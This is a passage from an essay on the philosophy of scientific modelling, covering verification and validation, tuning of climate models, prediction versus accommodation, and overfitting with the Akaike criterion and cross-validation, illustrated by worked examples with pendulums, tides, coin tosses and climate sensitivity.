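Both sides recognise a practical difficulty that matters more than whether the features are new. A simulation's output may agree with the data because errors in how the program solves its equations happen to cancel errors in the equations themselves. Modellers distinguish verification, checking that the program solves its equations accurately, from validation, checking that the equations represent the world well enough.

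In the pendulum program, for example, the method with steps of 0.02 seconds makes the swings grow by about 5 per cent a second, although the equation implies that they stay the same size. Suppose the real pendulum loses almost no energy to friction, but the modeller wrongly adds enough air resistance to shrink the swings by 5 per cent a second. The two errors cancel, and the simulated pendulum swings steadily, like the real one. If the modeller halves the step to 0.01 seconds, the error in the method also halves, so the simulated swings shrink by about 2.5 per cent a second. The fit is worse because the calculation is more accurate, and this exposes the fault in the model.

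Frigg and Reiss therefore want modellers to keep the two questions apart. Winsberg doubts that they can. Large models often have no exact solution to compare with, and modellers sometimes choose equations because they compensate for errors in the method of calculation. The encyclopedia mentions one such technique, which Akio Arakawa devised for simulating the atmosphere. Winsberg's description of practice seems fair, but it is also a reason to be careful about using such models in new conditions, because errors that cancel in today's climate may not cancel in a warmer one.

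### What a match with observations tests

Parker complained in 2008 that much evaluation of simulations consists of "little more than side-by-side comparison of simulation output and observational data", such as judging whether two maps or curves look alike. Parker wanted evaluators to ask how likely the simulation would be to give the same result if the hypothesis being tested were false. The idea comes from Deborah Mayo, who holds that a hypothesis gains support only from a test it would probably have failed if it were wrong.

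For the pendulum, comparing the two swings at one step length is a poor test of whether the modeller has the right air resistance, because the program can produce a steady swing with the wrong air resistance. Repeating the run with shorter steps is a much better test. Parker recommends compiling the standard ways simulations go wrong and how to detect each one. Experimenters routinely do this for their instruments, checking for each kind of error they expect.

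Comparing models that differ in only one respect can also help. Nguyen, in *Using Computer Simulations for Hypothesis-Testing and Prediction*, gives an example from research on working memory, the ability to keep something in mind for a few seconds. One hypothesis is that certain neurons stay active the whole time, and another is that the connections between neurons change temporarily. Researchers could build two models that share the same assumptions about how neurons signal and differ only on this point. If one model fits people's behaviour and brain activity better, the result favours its hypothesis, but only given the shared assumptions. If those assumptions are far from the truth, the researchers have learned only which hypothesis would be more likely if the assumptions were true.

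Climate models include so many interacting processes that even a clear failure may be hard to interpret. RealClimate gives the example of the "double ITCZ", a long-standing error in which many models add a second band of heavy rain to the real one near the equator (the ITCZ). Everyone agrees that the models are wrong, but nobody can easily trace the error to one faulty idea or line of code. Climate scientists get further by comparing particular processes, such as how clouds respond to warmer water, than by comparing maps of the final rainfall. They also compare models with each other. *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons* (O'Loughlin, 2023) describes how they use physical reasoning and statistical methods to work out why only some models have an error, and suggests collecting known errors in a shared repertoire.

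### Judging a model by its purpose

All this assumes that there is a hypothesis to test. Parker argues that climate modellers should test whether a model is adequate for a particular purpose, rather than whether it is true, because they already know that their models contain false assumptions. She set out this view for climate models in 2009 and more generally in *Model Evaluation: An Adequacy-for-Purpose View* (2020). Rykiel had asked much the same question about ecological models, but Parker develops it into an account of what the evidence about a model supports.

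On this view, a model can be judged good only for a particular purpose, such as estimating the rise in global average temperature by 2050 to within half a degree, for a given path of emissions. Whether the model is adequate depends on who is using it and how, as well as on how closely it resembles the world. A tidal model that takes three days to run is useless for forecasting tomorrow's tide, even if it represents the harbour accurately.

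Parker's view is an alternative to calling a model a theory, denying that it is one, or treating it as a source of hypotheses. The cosines fitted to Bombay's tides are adequate for bringing in ships but not for planning a dredging operation, and no one has to decide whether they also amount to a theory. The view also explains why scientists persist with models that have serious faults. Held (2015), a climate scientist, acknowledges that global models have trouble simulating the Earth's overall energy balance, but he regards their simulation of the large-scale winds as "one of the great triumphs of computer simulation in all of science". Both judgments can hold because someone studying the winds may not need the energy balance to be exactly right.

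Different purposes also call for different evidence. Nguyen argues that a model used to test explanations must rest on well-supported theory, but a model used for prediction, such as a neural network, need not. Parker thinks that detailed forecasts of one system may have to meet stricter standards than conclusions about how a class of systems generally behaves.

The view is less helpful when the purpose is to explain something. A model is adequate for explaining the nerve impulse only if it gets something right about how the impulse works, so we still have to ask what the model represents and whether it does so correctly. The philosophers who disagree about Hodgkin and Huxley's equations could all adopt Parker's vocabulary and still disagree. For forecasting and planning, however, judging a model by its purpose is a clear improvement, because people can check whether a forecast was accurate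 enough.

### Why past fit is not enough

Unfortunately, the forecasts that people most want from climate models are the ones they can't yet check. A model may be adequate for reproducing the last century and inadequate for projecting the next one, and a good fit to the past won't reveal the difference. A very simple climate model is enough to show why:

warming = S × (G − A)

G is the heating effect of greenhouse gases, and A is the cooling effect of aerosols, small particles from sources such as coal smoke that reflect sunlight. Both are in watts per square metre. S is the climate's sensitivity, in degrees of warming for each watt per square metre. Suppose G has been 3 so far, the temperature has risen by 1 degree, and scientists know only that A is between 0.5 and 1.5. Suppose also that G later rises to 6 and cleaner air reduces A to zero.

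| | Low sensitivity | High sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| Past aerosol cooling (A) | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Past warming | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Future warming | 2.4 | 4.0 |

Both versions reproduce the past exactly, but their projections differ by 1.6 degrees. On Parker's question, the match gives no reason to prefer one value of S over the other, because a modeller who can adjust A freely within that range could have matched the record with any S between 0.40 and 0.67.

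This is a serious objection to inferring future adequacy from past agreement, but Parker doesn't recommend that inference. She has stressed how hard it is to tell what a climate model's fit with past data implies about its adequacy for long-term projection. Scientists can also narrow the range with satellite measurements of aerosols, studies of the cooling after volcanic eruptions (which reduce sunlight for a year or two), or evidence of ancient climates. The physics behind the model matters a great deal too. A formula that correctly describes how carbon dioxide absorbs heat should still do so in 2100, whereas a cloud formula adjusted to today's weather might not work then.

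### Tuning and using data twice

Climate modellers tune the free parameters in their formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes, often until the energy reaching the Earth from the sun roughly balances the energy leaving it. Without tuning, a simulated climate can drift hotter or colder even when nothing is supposed to be changing. Modellers used to say little about this in public. Gavin (2016), in *Tuning in to climate models*, welcomed a growing openness and was working on a description of how the main American modelling centres tune their models.

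Tuning to the historical rise in temperature is the most delicate case, because people often cite a model's match with that rise as a reason to trust it. In 2020 Thorsten Mauritsen and Erich Roeckner described tuning a model from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology in Hamburg this way. They expected an early version to warm too much over the period of instrumental records, so they altered its clouds until a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually warm it by about 3 degrees. The finished model matched the record well, but that match is accommodation. Other groups say that they don't tune to the warming trend directly, but they all know the trend, and a group whose model got it badly wrong would probably look for a mistake.

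Many climate scientists conclude that data used to tune a model can't also count in its favour. But the philosophers Katie Steele and Charlotte Werndl argue in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation* (2013) that using the same data for both can be entirely proper, because tuning a model is itself a way of finding out which versions of it the data support.

Suppose two models each have a cloud setting with five possible values, all equally likely at first. Three values reproduce the warming record in the first model, but only one does in the second. Calibration rules out the values that fail to reproduce the record. The record also favours the first model by three to one, because a value picked at random was three times as likely to succeed in that model. The modeller has used the record only once, to assess five versions of each model, and it would be strange to accept what it implies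 about the settings but ignore what it implies about the models.

Steele and Werndl's argument refutes a blanket ban on using data twice, but it doesn't make every tuned match strong evidence. In this example, the evidence comes as much from the settings that failed as from the ones that worked, so a modeller who reports only the final fit leaves out most of the evidence. If all five values had succeeded in both models, the record would not have favoured either. Steele and Werndl also distinguish between supporting one model over another and showing that a model is adequate for projecting the future, and they accept that the evidence may often be too weak to show adequacy. In the simple climate model, for instance, the record would not help anyone choose between the two sensitivities.

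### The record of past projections

The best check on a model's adequacy for projection is to compare its projections with what later happens. In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*, Zeke Hausfather and colleagues (2020) did this for 17 projections of global average temperature published between 1970 and 2007. Because the projections came first, nobody could have tuned the models to the later temperatures.

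Ten of the 17 projections were consistent with the observed warming. But a projection can fail because the modelers misjudged future emissions, which depend more on politics and technology than on the physics of the climate. To allow for this, Hausfather and colleagues also compared the warming per unit of added heating in each projection with the real figure. On this test, 14 of the 17 were consistent with observations. For example, in the scenario James Hansen considered most plausible in his 1988 projection, the Earth warmed roughly 50% more than it really did, largely because he expected more methane and more of the chlorine gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Given the true amounts, his model would have come close to the observed warming.

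Whether a correction made after the event is an excuse depends on the projection's purpose. Hansen's main scenario from 1988 gave a poor estimate of how warm the world would be thirty years later, but quite a good one of how much warming a given amount of greenhouse gas would cause. Governments deciding how much to reduce emissions need the second estimate, so the score of 14 out of 17 is more relevant to them. That score depends on estimates of how much heating really occurred, which are uncertain, mainly because of aerosols, and this uncertainty makes it easier for a projection to count as consistent.

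Geoffrey Supran, Stefan Rahmstorf and Naomi Oreskes (2023) later reached a similar result with a different set of projections, recorded by scientists at the oil company Exxon, later ExxonMobil, between 1977 and 2003. They found that between 63 and 83 per cent of these projections had been accurate.

This is much better evidence than agreement with the twentieth-century record, since the projections could easily have failed. It supports the view that these models are adequate for projecting global average temperature over a few decades of moderate warming. It is much weaker evidence that they are adequate for projecting rainfall in a particular region, or conditions in a world 4 degrees warmer.

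The good record of older climate models does not guarantee that newer ones are reliable. Several models released around 2019 would eventually warm by more than 5 degrees if carbon dioxide doubled. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used evidence from physics, past climates and observed warming to judge that the true figure is very likely between 2 and 5 degrees. The panel therefore combined the models' output with this other evidence for its main projections of global temperature, instead of just averaging the models. Many of the newer models represent clouds in more detail than older ones do, so added realism does not always make a model more adequate for its purpose.

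## Whether data used to build a model can support it

The record of past climate projections is persuasive partly because the projections came before the observations. Philosophers call the general view predictivism: evidence supports a theory more strongly when the theory predicted it than when the theory was built to fit it. They were debating this view long before there were computers.

In the 1840s, Whewell argued that a theory that correctly predicts something surprising must be true, because luck cannot explain its success. He had in mind successes such as those of the wave theory of light, which physicists had used to predict a bright spot at the centre of a small disc's shadow. John Stuart Mill replied that such predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation*, 2018), and found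 it strange that scientists should put any weight on them. John Maynard Keynes took Mill's side in 1921. He argued that someone who proposes a hypothesis before seeing the data usually has another reason for it, and that this reason and the data together make the hypothesis credible, so a mere guess is no more credible for having come before the data.

Popper thought evidence should count only when it came from a risky prediction, one that people without the theory would expect to fail. He complained that supporters of Freud's psychoanalysis could explain any behaviour once it had happened. Einstein's general theory of relativity, by contrast, implied that starlight passing close to the sun would bend by a definite amount, and the astronomers who photographed the eclipse of 1919 might have found that it didn't. But Popper only partly supports predictivists, because he denied that any number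 of successes could make a theory even probable. He thought scientists could go on using a theory for now if it survived its tests.

### From the date to the use of the data

Results known before a theory was proposed can still support it, as the orbit of Mercury shows. The point at which Mercury comes closest to the sun shifts slowly around the sun, and nineteenth-century astronomers had found that it moves about 43 seconds of arc per century further than Newton's theory could explain. In 1915 Einstein calculated the missing amount from general relativity, and physicists regard this as some of the best evidence for the theory. Popper's account would not count it as a novel prediction, because the result was already known. A rule about dates also makes the strength of evidence depend on accidents. If astronomers had neglected Mercury until 1920, the same 43 seconds would have counted for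 more.

Elie Zahar proposed in 1973 that a fact's support for a theory depends on how the fact was used to build the theory. Most philosophers now use a version of this idea called use-novelty. A fact is use-novel for a theory if nobody built the theory to fit it, even if the fact was already well known.

The change created a difficulty, because it is harder to find out what a theorist used than to look up a date. Einstein had tried an earlier version of his theory on Mercury in 1913 and got only 18 seconds, and he later gave this as one of his reasons for abandoning that version. So Mercury had some influence on the theory, although Einstein did not set any number in it to match the orbit. Douglas and Magnus's *State of the field* lists Mercury among several famous cases that scholars have repeatedly examined without agreeing on what they show about prediction.

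Use-novelty also seems to make a fact's support for a theory depend on how a scientist arrived at the theory. Alan Musgrave objected that if two scientists reached the same theory by different routes, and only one of them used a certain fact, the fact would support one scientist's theory and not the other's, which can't be right because the theories are the same.

### Fitted hypotheses that the data support

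Some predictivists went further and said that data used to construct a hypothesis give it no support. Giere argued in 1984 that if the known facts were used to construct the hypothesis, then "these facts had no chance of refuting the hypothesis", so their agreement with it is not evidence for it.

*Fitting your theory to the facts* (Howson, 1990) gives a simple counterexample. An urn contains black and white tickets in an unknown proportion. A statistician draws 1,000 tickets, putting each one back, and 620 are black. The statistician then proposes that between 59 and 65 per cent of the tickets in the urn are black. The data strongly support this hypothesis, even though it was built from them. Howson argues that Giere confused the experiment with its result. The draw could have produced 400 black tickets, which would have counted heavily against the hypothesis, even though the statistician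 would then have proposed a different one.

Deborah Mayo gives an even simpler example. A teacher adds up the test scores of a class, divides by the number of students and announces that the average is 1121. This procedure is bound to give an average that fits the scores, whatever they are. Giere's argument depends on the further claim that the procedure would give 1121 whatever the true average is, which does not follow and is false.

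Dellsén (2025) points out in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction* that the ban would also have absurd results. Suppose a theory has made many successful predictions, and someone then modifies it to fit one more result while keeping its agreement with the others. Because the new version was designed to fit all the results, the ban leaves it with no support, while the original keeps all its support despite being less accurate.

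These replies refute the ban, but they use easy cases. Nobody doubts that the urn has a fixed proportion of black tickets or that averages are calculated by addition and division. Models of the climate or the mind rest on disputed assumptions.

### Calling coin tosses

Even philosophers who accept that data used to build a model can support it usually feel that prediction counts for something extra. Douglas and Magnus imagine a scientist who secretly collects data, adjusts a theory to fit them, then announces the result as a prediction and "confirms" it in public. Most of us would say that this scientist has exaggerated the evidence as well as lied about the order of events, and the evidence could be exaggerated only if something besides fit counted.

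The best-known explanation comes from Maher (1988), in *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*. One person watches 99 tosses of an ordinary-looking coin, then lists the results and predicts heads on the next toss. Another person predicts all 100 tosses in advance, including heads on the last, and gets the first 99 right. Both have asserted the same 100 results, of which the first 99 are known to be correct. Yet the people Maher asked gave the first person about an even chance of being right about the last toss, and were nearly certain that the second would be.

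A calculation with 20 tosses shows why. Suppose the chance that a given person has a method that always works is one in a million, and that everyone else guesses. A guesser calls 20 tosses correctly with a probability of 1 in 2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The odds that a successful caller has a method are therefore

(1/1,000,000 × 1) / (999,999/1,000,000 × 1/1,048,576) ≈ 1.05

or about even.

| Correct calls | Chance that a guesser gets them all | Odds that the caller has a method | Chance that the next call is right |
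|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 1 to 977 | 50.05% |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | about even | 76% |
| 30 | 1 in 1.07 billion | 1,074 to 1 | 99.95% |

Someone who recites 20 known coin tosses will get them all right with or without a method for predicting them. The odds of guessing all 20 by chance are still about one in a million, but the recital gives no reason to expect the person's next call to be better than a guess.

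In this example, prediction matters because it is a sign that whoever or whatever produced the hypothesis is reliable. Philosophers call this weak predictivism, as opposed to the strong view that prediction is better in itself. If we already knew that the caller was guessing, 20 correct calls would not be evidence about the next one. Maher's conclusion also depends on assumptions about the set-up. It would fail, for example, if an experimenter tossed the coin beforehand and asked for predictions only when the last toss was tails, because a caller who had been right so far and said heads for the last toss would certainly be wrong.

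Maher thinks chemists reasoned in this way about Dmitri Mendeleev, whose table of 1871 arranged 62 elements and left gaps for others. After chemists found two of the missing elements, gallium and scandium, confidence in the table rose sharply, and the Royal Society gave Mendeleev a medal in 1882, before anyone found a third. Two extra elements add little to the evidence from 62, so Maher concludes that the success of Mendeleev's method impressed chemists. Other scholars dispute this history and think the table's success with the known elements mattered more.

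Scientists today don't agree either. Schindler, in *Predictivism and avoidance of ad hoc-ness*, surveyed 492 of them and found that 54.7 per cent of the natural scientists thought new phenomena predicted by a theory were better evidence for it than known phenomena it explained. Only 36.4 per cent of the social scientists thought so, and somewhat more of them said the two count equally.

### A coin that alternates

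Marc Lange changed one detail of Maher's story. Suppose the 99 tosses strictly alternate between tails and heads, and both people say the pattern will continue. We then trust the reciter about as much as the caller, so the difference in trust in the original story can't be due simply to one person having predicted the tosses and the other having accommodated them.

Lange's explanation is that an irregular list of results looks like what philosophers call an arbitrary conjunction, a set of claims so unconnected that checking some gives us no evidence about the rest. If someone predicts such a list correctly, we start to suspect a connection we can't see, whereas the connection in an alternating list is obvious even without a prediction.

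Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that something makes the coin alternate, starting with tails. Seeing 20 alternating tosses then raises that chance to about one in two, whether or not anyone predicted them. An irregular sequence gets much less support, because there are more than a million possible sequences of 20 tosses and nobody has a reason to expect one irregular sequence rather than another. A one-in-a-million chance that something fixes the sequence therefore has to be divided among them all, and seeing the 20 tosses only raises the observed sequence's share back to one in a million.

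Keynes said something close to this. The alternating hypothesis had something in its favour before the coin was tossed, and the irregular one didn't, unless the person who called it knew something. Howson makes the same point about theories with free parameters. Suppose two theories are equally likely at first, and one implies a certain result, while the other implies it for only one of ten equally likely settings of a parameter. The first theory starts with a probability of 50 per cent, and the correctly set version of the second with 5 per cent. When the result comes in, the first is ten times as probable as the fitted version of the second. The calculation doesn't depend on when anyone thought of either theory, even though the first theory's advantage looks like a reward for prediction.

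### Fudging, hunting and luck

Scientists have reasons to want their theories to succeed, and Peter Lipton argued that a scientist who already knows the right answer will be tempted to force the theory to give it. For example, chemists once held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston. When some things turned out to gain weight as they burned, supporters suggested that phlogiston had negative weight, which fitted the measurements but little else. A scientist who doesn't know the answer has no such temptation. Colleagues could in principle check whether a theory has been fudged, but people are poor judges of this, especially in their own work, so it helps to know that the data came after the theory. A fudge is even easier to miss in a program with thousands of lines of code.

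By Mayo's standard, a fitted hypothesis deserves suspicion if it has not passed a severe test, meaning one that a false hypothesis would probably fail. The hypothesis that the scores average 1121 passes, because calculating the average would have given a different number if the hypothesis were false. She contrasts this with a study that compared many features of how parents had brought up infants, such as weaning and toilet training, with many later traits, such as nail-biting. If the researchers had compared 200 unrelated pairs at the usual 5 per cent threshold, they could have expected about ten "significant" relationships. A hypothesis chosen because it was the strongest relationship in such results has not passed a severe test, because the search would probably have found something even if none of the features and traits were related.

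Whether data support a model built from them depends partly on how likely the building procedure was to make a false hypothesis fit the data well. Hitchcock and Sober have a related worry about overfitting, and think prediction matters mainly when we can't check for overfitting directly.

Dellsén argues that accommodation has an advantage of its own. Scientists who have published a prediction have a motive to fake or massage data to confirm it, but nobody can have faked old data to suit a hypothesis that didn't exist yet. Dellsén applies this to tuned climate models, whose critics can't reasonably claim that someone doctored the older records to fit them. The argument seems right, and it is compatible with weak predictivism because the advantage it claims for accommodation is different from the one weak predictivism claims for prediction. But it matters less where the people who take the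 measurements have no stake in the model, and it doesn't address the more common worry that someone has doctored the model to fit the data.

Syrjänen (2022) attacks predictivism more thoroughly in *The Epistemic Role of Prediction in Science*, a doctoral dissertation from the University of Helsinki. Syrjänen accepts that fudging, overfitting and hunting for hypotheses are real problems, but argues that prediction has corresponding problems and that its remaining advantage is small. A theory can often make up for that advantage by accommodating more data. Syrjänen also stresses that science is a long competition in which many people try many theories, so some false theories will make successful predictions.

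If a million people each guessed the results of 20 coin tosses, there would be a 61 per cent chance that at least one of them got every toss right. Someone who had put the odds at a million to one against anybody having a method for predicting the tosses would learn almost nothing from meeting the winner. To judge a successful prediction, we need to know how many others failed, but researchers seldom publish failed models.

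### Conditional support

*Theory-Confirmation and History* (Worrall, 2006) gives the most useful account for computational models. Worrall divides a theory into a core idea and the details that scientists add to it, and asks which of them a piece of evidence supports.

Take a physicist who accepts that light is a wave and wants to know the wavelength of the yellow light from a sodium lamp. The wave theory doesn't specify it. The physicist shines the light through two narrow slits and measures the bright bands, or fringes, on a screen. According to the theory,

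λ = dX / √(X² + D²)

where λ is the wavelength, d the distance between the slits, D the distance to the screen, and X the distance from the central fringe to the next. If the slits are 0.1 millimetres apart, the screen is a metre away and X is 5.89 millimetres, the wavelength is 589 millionths of a millimetre.

The measurement of X gives anyone who accepts the wave theory as good a reason as there could be to accept the wavelength calculated from it. It gives someone who doubts the theory no reason to change their mind, because a different value of X would have led to a different wavelength. Worrall calls this conditional support. The measurement supports the version of the theory with that wavelength only if the wave theory itself has support from somewhere else.

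Worrall gives the example of a creationist who says that God made the world in 4004 BC, complete with patterns in the rocks that look like the remains of extinct animals. Because the fossils fit this claim perfectly, they give someone who is already a creationist an excellent reason to hold this version of creationism, but no reason for anyone to become a creationist. The logic is the same as for the sodium lamp, but the wave theory had plenty of other evidence behind it.

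One way to support the core itself is to use the completed theory to predict something else. Once the wavelength is fixed, the physicist can calculate that light passing through a single slit 0.2 millimetres wide will produce its first dark band about 2.9 millimetres from the centre of the screen. The band could have been somewhere else, so finding it there supports the wave theory as well as the wavelength.

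Evidence can also support a model's core assumptions by following naturally from them. Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but every couple of years it slows down, moves westward for a while and then turns east again. A planet on a simple circular path around a stationary Earth would never do this, so Ptolemaic astronomers put Mars on a smaller circle, an epicycle, whose centre moved around the larger one, and chose the epicycle's size and speed to reproduce the reversals. The reversals supported that epicycle for people who already believed that the Earth stood still, but they didn't support that belief, because they didn't follow from it.

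In Copernicus's system, the Earth moves around the sun faster than Mars and regularly overtakes it, which makes Mars appear to go backwards. In 79 years Mars goes round the sky 42 times and reverses 37 times. In Copernicus's system the two numbers must add up to 79, because the Earth completes 79 orbits while Mars completes 42, and so overtakes it 37 times. Ptolemy's system would have worked equally well with some other number of reversals. Worrall concludes that Copernicus's theory predicted the reversals, even though people had watched them for many centuries. Copernicus still needed epicycles of his own to get the exact positions right.

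Ptolemy's epicycle also had a consequence that its designers hadn't built in. It implied that Mars should be closest to the Earth, and therefore brightest, when it reverses direction. This is correct and was an independent success, although Worrall could find no Ptolemaic astronomer who had noticed it. It wouldn't have favoured Ptolemy's theory over Copernicus's, which has the same consequence.

Worrall's account also answers Musgrave's objection about the two scientists. Whether the wave theory fixes the wavelength of sodium light depends on the theory, not on what any scientist knew or did. Someone who correctly guessed 589 nanometres would not have shown that the theory requires that value. Schindler replies that Worrall has offered two accounts, one about what scientists used and one about free parameters, and that they can lead to different conclusions. For example, Einstein had Mercury's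 orbit in mind while he was working on general relativity, but the theory has no parameter that he could have adjusted to fit it. The account based on parameters gives the more sensible result here. Schindler adds that dates are still useful, because data that didn't exist when a theory was built can't have been used to adjust it to fit.

In *Prediction and accommodation revisited* (2013), Worrall argues that Maher's view is a less well formulated version of his own and that Lange's diagnosis is mistaken. The weakest part of Worrall's account is probably the word "naturally". An opponent could give Copernicus's Mars an epicycle that exactly cancelled the reversals, so the core of the theory alone doesn't imply them. We have to judge that the epicycle would be contrived, and in less familiar cases people will judge differently.

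Syrjänen builds on Worrall's approach but drops the question of which data the theorist used, and proposes judging a theory by four "predictive virtues": veridicality, specificity, scope and counterfactual depth. Roughly, these concern whether its predictions are true, how exact they are, how much they cover, and whether they extend to conditions other than the actual ones. The cosines fitted to the tides at Bombay do well on the first two and badly on the others, because they cannot predict the tides at another harbour or the tides that a nearer moon would produce. This describes their strengths and weaknesses better than saying that they accommodate the record.

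### What a calibrated model's fit supports

Worrall's distinction applies to calibration. Suppose a modeller simulates the tide at Bombay using the equations for moving water, with one free parameter, the friction of the sea bed. The modeller adjusts the friction until the average range of the simulated tide matches the record, and gets a value of 0.0025.

The match supports a friction value of 0.0025 over other values, provided the equations and the depth soundings are right. It gives hardly any support to the equations, because a modeller with slightly wrong equations could probably have matched the average range by using a different amount of friction. But the equations are well supported by evidence from other harbours and from laboratory tanks, and that support also applies to the calibrated model.

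The modeller used only the average range to set the friction, so the times of high water and the day-to-day changes in range can still test the model. If the model gets them right with the friction left at 0.0025, they support the equations as well as the friction value. To judge how strongly a good fit supports a model, we therefore need to know which features of the data the modeller used and how many were left over, as well as how close the simulated curve is to the recorded one.

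The record gives less support to the simulation of German grammar schools. It supports setting the free parameter κ at 0.5 only if we already assume that schools fill vacancies by a kind of weighted lottery. There was no independent reason to think they did, and in fact they didn't. So 0.5 is a good value for κ within the model, but it may not measure anything in the schools.

Calibration can also determine a model's form, not just the value of one number. Binz and colleagues used it to choose the form of their revised rule for weighing experts, which averages two older rules. Even a psychologist who accepted both older rules would have no reason, apart from the data used for calibration, to think that people average them.

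However, Worrall goes too far in saying that data used to fix a parameter give no reason at all to accept the core. That is true of the creationist, who could have accommodated any pattern in any rock, but most models can't fit every possible record. If the German schools had mixed and then separated again, probably no value of κ would have reproduced that pattern, and the record would have counted against the whole model. The fact that some value did work is therefore slight evidence for the core. Steele and Werndl's defence of using climate data twice relies on the same point. How much a successful calibration supports the core depends on how many other records the modeller could have matched just as well.

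## How a model's flexibility weakens a good fit

Researchers who publish a good fit rarely list the results their model could not have fitted. In *How persuasive is a good fit?*, Roberts and Pashler (2000) called it a mistake to treat a close fit to data as grounds for believing a theory with free parameters. They said a reader needs to know how much the theory could not have fitted, how firmly the data rule out the outcomes it could not fit, and how likely other outcomes were.

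In a memory experiment, people learn a list of words, and a psychologist tests them after a day and again after a week. Every possible result is a point in a square, with the day's score along the bottom and the week's score up the side, both from 0 to 100 per cent. One theory holds that people remember exactly half as much after a week as after a day, so it allows only the results on a single line across the square. Another theory has a free parameter for the rate of forgetting, which the psychologist can adjust to match any result in half the square, where the week's score is no higher than the day's.

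Suppose the scores are 60 after a day and 30 after a week. Both theories fit perfectly, but the theory with the fixed rate could have failed in far more ways. How much credit it deserves also depends on the precision of the data. If the psychologist tested only a few people, the true score after a week might be anywhere from 10 to 50, and many results that the theory rules out would agree with the data just as well. The theory with the adjustable rate rules out half the square, but only results in which people remember more after a week than after a day, and hardly anyone expected those.

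One of Roberts and Pashler's examples is a neural network that Jonathan Cohen, Kevin Dunbar and James McClelland published in 1990. It models the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of a word's ink when the word spells a different colour. Cohen and his colleagues fitted the network to six sets of results, adjusting some of its many free parameters separately for each set. They concluded that skills such as reading are automatic to varying degrees, rather than all or nothing. But they had not tried to fit a model in which automaticity is all or nothing, so readers could not tell whether that model would have fitted too.

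Roberts and Pashler also wrote that they could find no theory supported mainly by good fits that had led to demonstrable progress. Joseph Rodgers and David Rowe, whose work they had criticised, replied in 2002 that developing a theory should begin, but not end, with good fits. They gave six examples of successful theories that had begun this way, including Johannes Kepler's account of planetary orbits. Roberts and Pashler answered that Kepler's case was good practice by their own standards, because anyone could see how the observations might have contradicted an ellipse. This makes their challenge hard to meet, since a fit that impresses us is usually one where we can see how the theory might have failed. Both sides agree that a theory is in trouble if it can't fit the data, and that when it does fit, someone still has to establish how difficult the test was.

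### Overfitting

Flexibility can also make a model predict badly. Suppose the water level in an initially empty tank rises by exactly one centimetre a minute, and a gauge reads one centimetre too high or too low. At 0, 1, 2 and 3 minutes it reads 1, 0, 3 and 2 centimetres. The best-fitting straight line misses all four readings, two of them by 1.2 centimetres. A cubic curve, which has four adjustable numbers instead of two, passes through every reading. At 4 minutes, when the water is 4 centimetres deep, the line predicts 3 centimetres and the cubic predicts −11.

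The cubic reproduces the gauge's errors along with the water's movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even a good theory will almost never fit noisy data perfectly.

A simpler curve helps only with random errors. If the gauge always read 3 centimetres too high, the line would also be 3 centimetres too high. McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, uses this point against philosophers who cite science to defend their preference for simple theories. These philosophers' data are largely intuitions, and errors in intuitions are usually in a consistent direction.

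### The Akaike criterion

In 1973 the statistician Hirotugu Akaike published a way to allow for overfitting without collecting new data. This is the criterion that Binz and colleagues used to compare rules for weighing experts:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters estimated from the data, and ln is the natural logarithm. L is the maximum likelihood, which is the probability (or probability density) of the observed data under the model with its best-fitting parameter values. A model with a lower AIC should predict new data from the same source better.

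The size of the penalty reflects how much fitting noise changes ln L. In a large sample, a parameter that corresponds to nothing real still raises ln L by about a half on average, because the modeller sets it to match some of the noise. New data contain different noise, so the same setting lowers ln L for those data by about a half on average. Subtracting 1 from ln L for each parameter corrects for both effects, and multiplying the result by −2 gives the formula.

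If the errors follow a normal distribution, AIC equals n ln(RSS/n) + 2k, apart from a constant that is the same for every model. Here n is the number of data points and RSS is the sum of the squared errors. Suppose a modeller fits ten points with a line, which has an RSS of 12, and with a cubic, which has an RSS of 10. The line has three parameters (its slope, its height and the typical size of the errors) and the cubic has five.

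line: 10 ln(12/10) + 2 × 3 = 1.8 + 6 = 7.8

cubic: 10 ln(10/10) + 2 × 5 = 0 + 10 = 10.0

The line wins although it fits worse. The cubic would need a squared error below about 8 to beat it. With 100 points and ten times the squared error for each curve, the line would score 24.2 and the cubic 10.0, and the cubic's lower score would win. The proportional improvement is the same, but noise is much less likely to produce it across 100 points than across ten.

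None of this implies that the world is simple. *Model Selection* argues that no universal principle favours simple hypotheses and that people who appeal to simplicity are relying on background facts. We trust a straight line for the tank because we know that taps run steadily and that this gauge is poor. A straight line would be a foolish choice for tide measurements from the same gauge, because tides rise and fall.

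### Penny and Annie

*Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (Hitchcock and Sober, 2004) uses Akaike's result to explain why prediction sometimes counts for more than accommodation. In its example, two scientists have the same data. Penny Predictor builds a theory from the first part and then predicts the rest accurately, while Annie Accommodator builds a theory from all the data.

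If Penny had overfitted the first part, her predictions would probably have failed. For example, a curve through the tank's first three readings predicts 10 centimetres for the fourth, but the gauge read 2. Penny's success is therefore evidence that she avoided overfitting, and we have no such evidence about Annie. This difference matters only when we can't compare their theories directly. If both scientists propose the same theory, or if we can calculate and compare the AIC scores of their theories, it makes no difference who predicted what. Hitchcock and Sober, like Maher, value prediction as a sign of something else, in their case a sensible balance between fit and simplicity.

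They don't say how often scientists are ignorant in this way. Such ignorance is probably common with published simulations, because an AIC score doesn't reflect the versions the modeller tried and dropped.

### Cross-validation

Cross-validation repeats Penny's test many times on the same data. The modeller leaves out part of the data, fits the model to the rest, predicts the missing part, and does the same with each of the other parts. For the tank, a line fitted to three readings misses the remaining one by 1.5 centimetres on average. A quadratic curve fits any three readings perfectly but misses the remaining one by 5.3 centimetres on average. With larger datasets, modellers usually divide the data at random into ten groups and leave out one group at a time.

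This method doesn't require counting parameters, so it works for models whose parameter count is a poor measure of their flexibility. But like any test on held-out data, it gives no evidence of transfer.

### The Bayesian penalty

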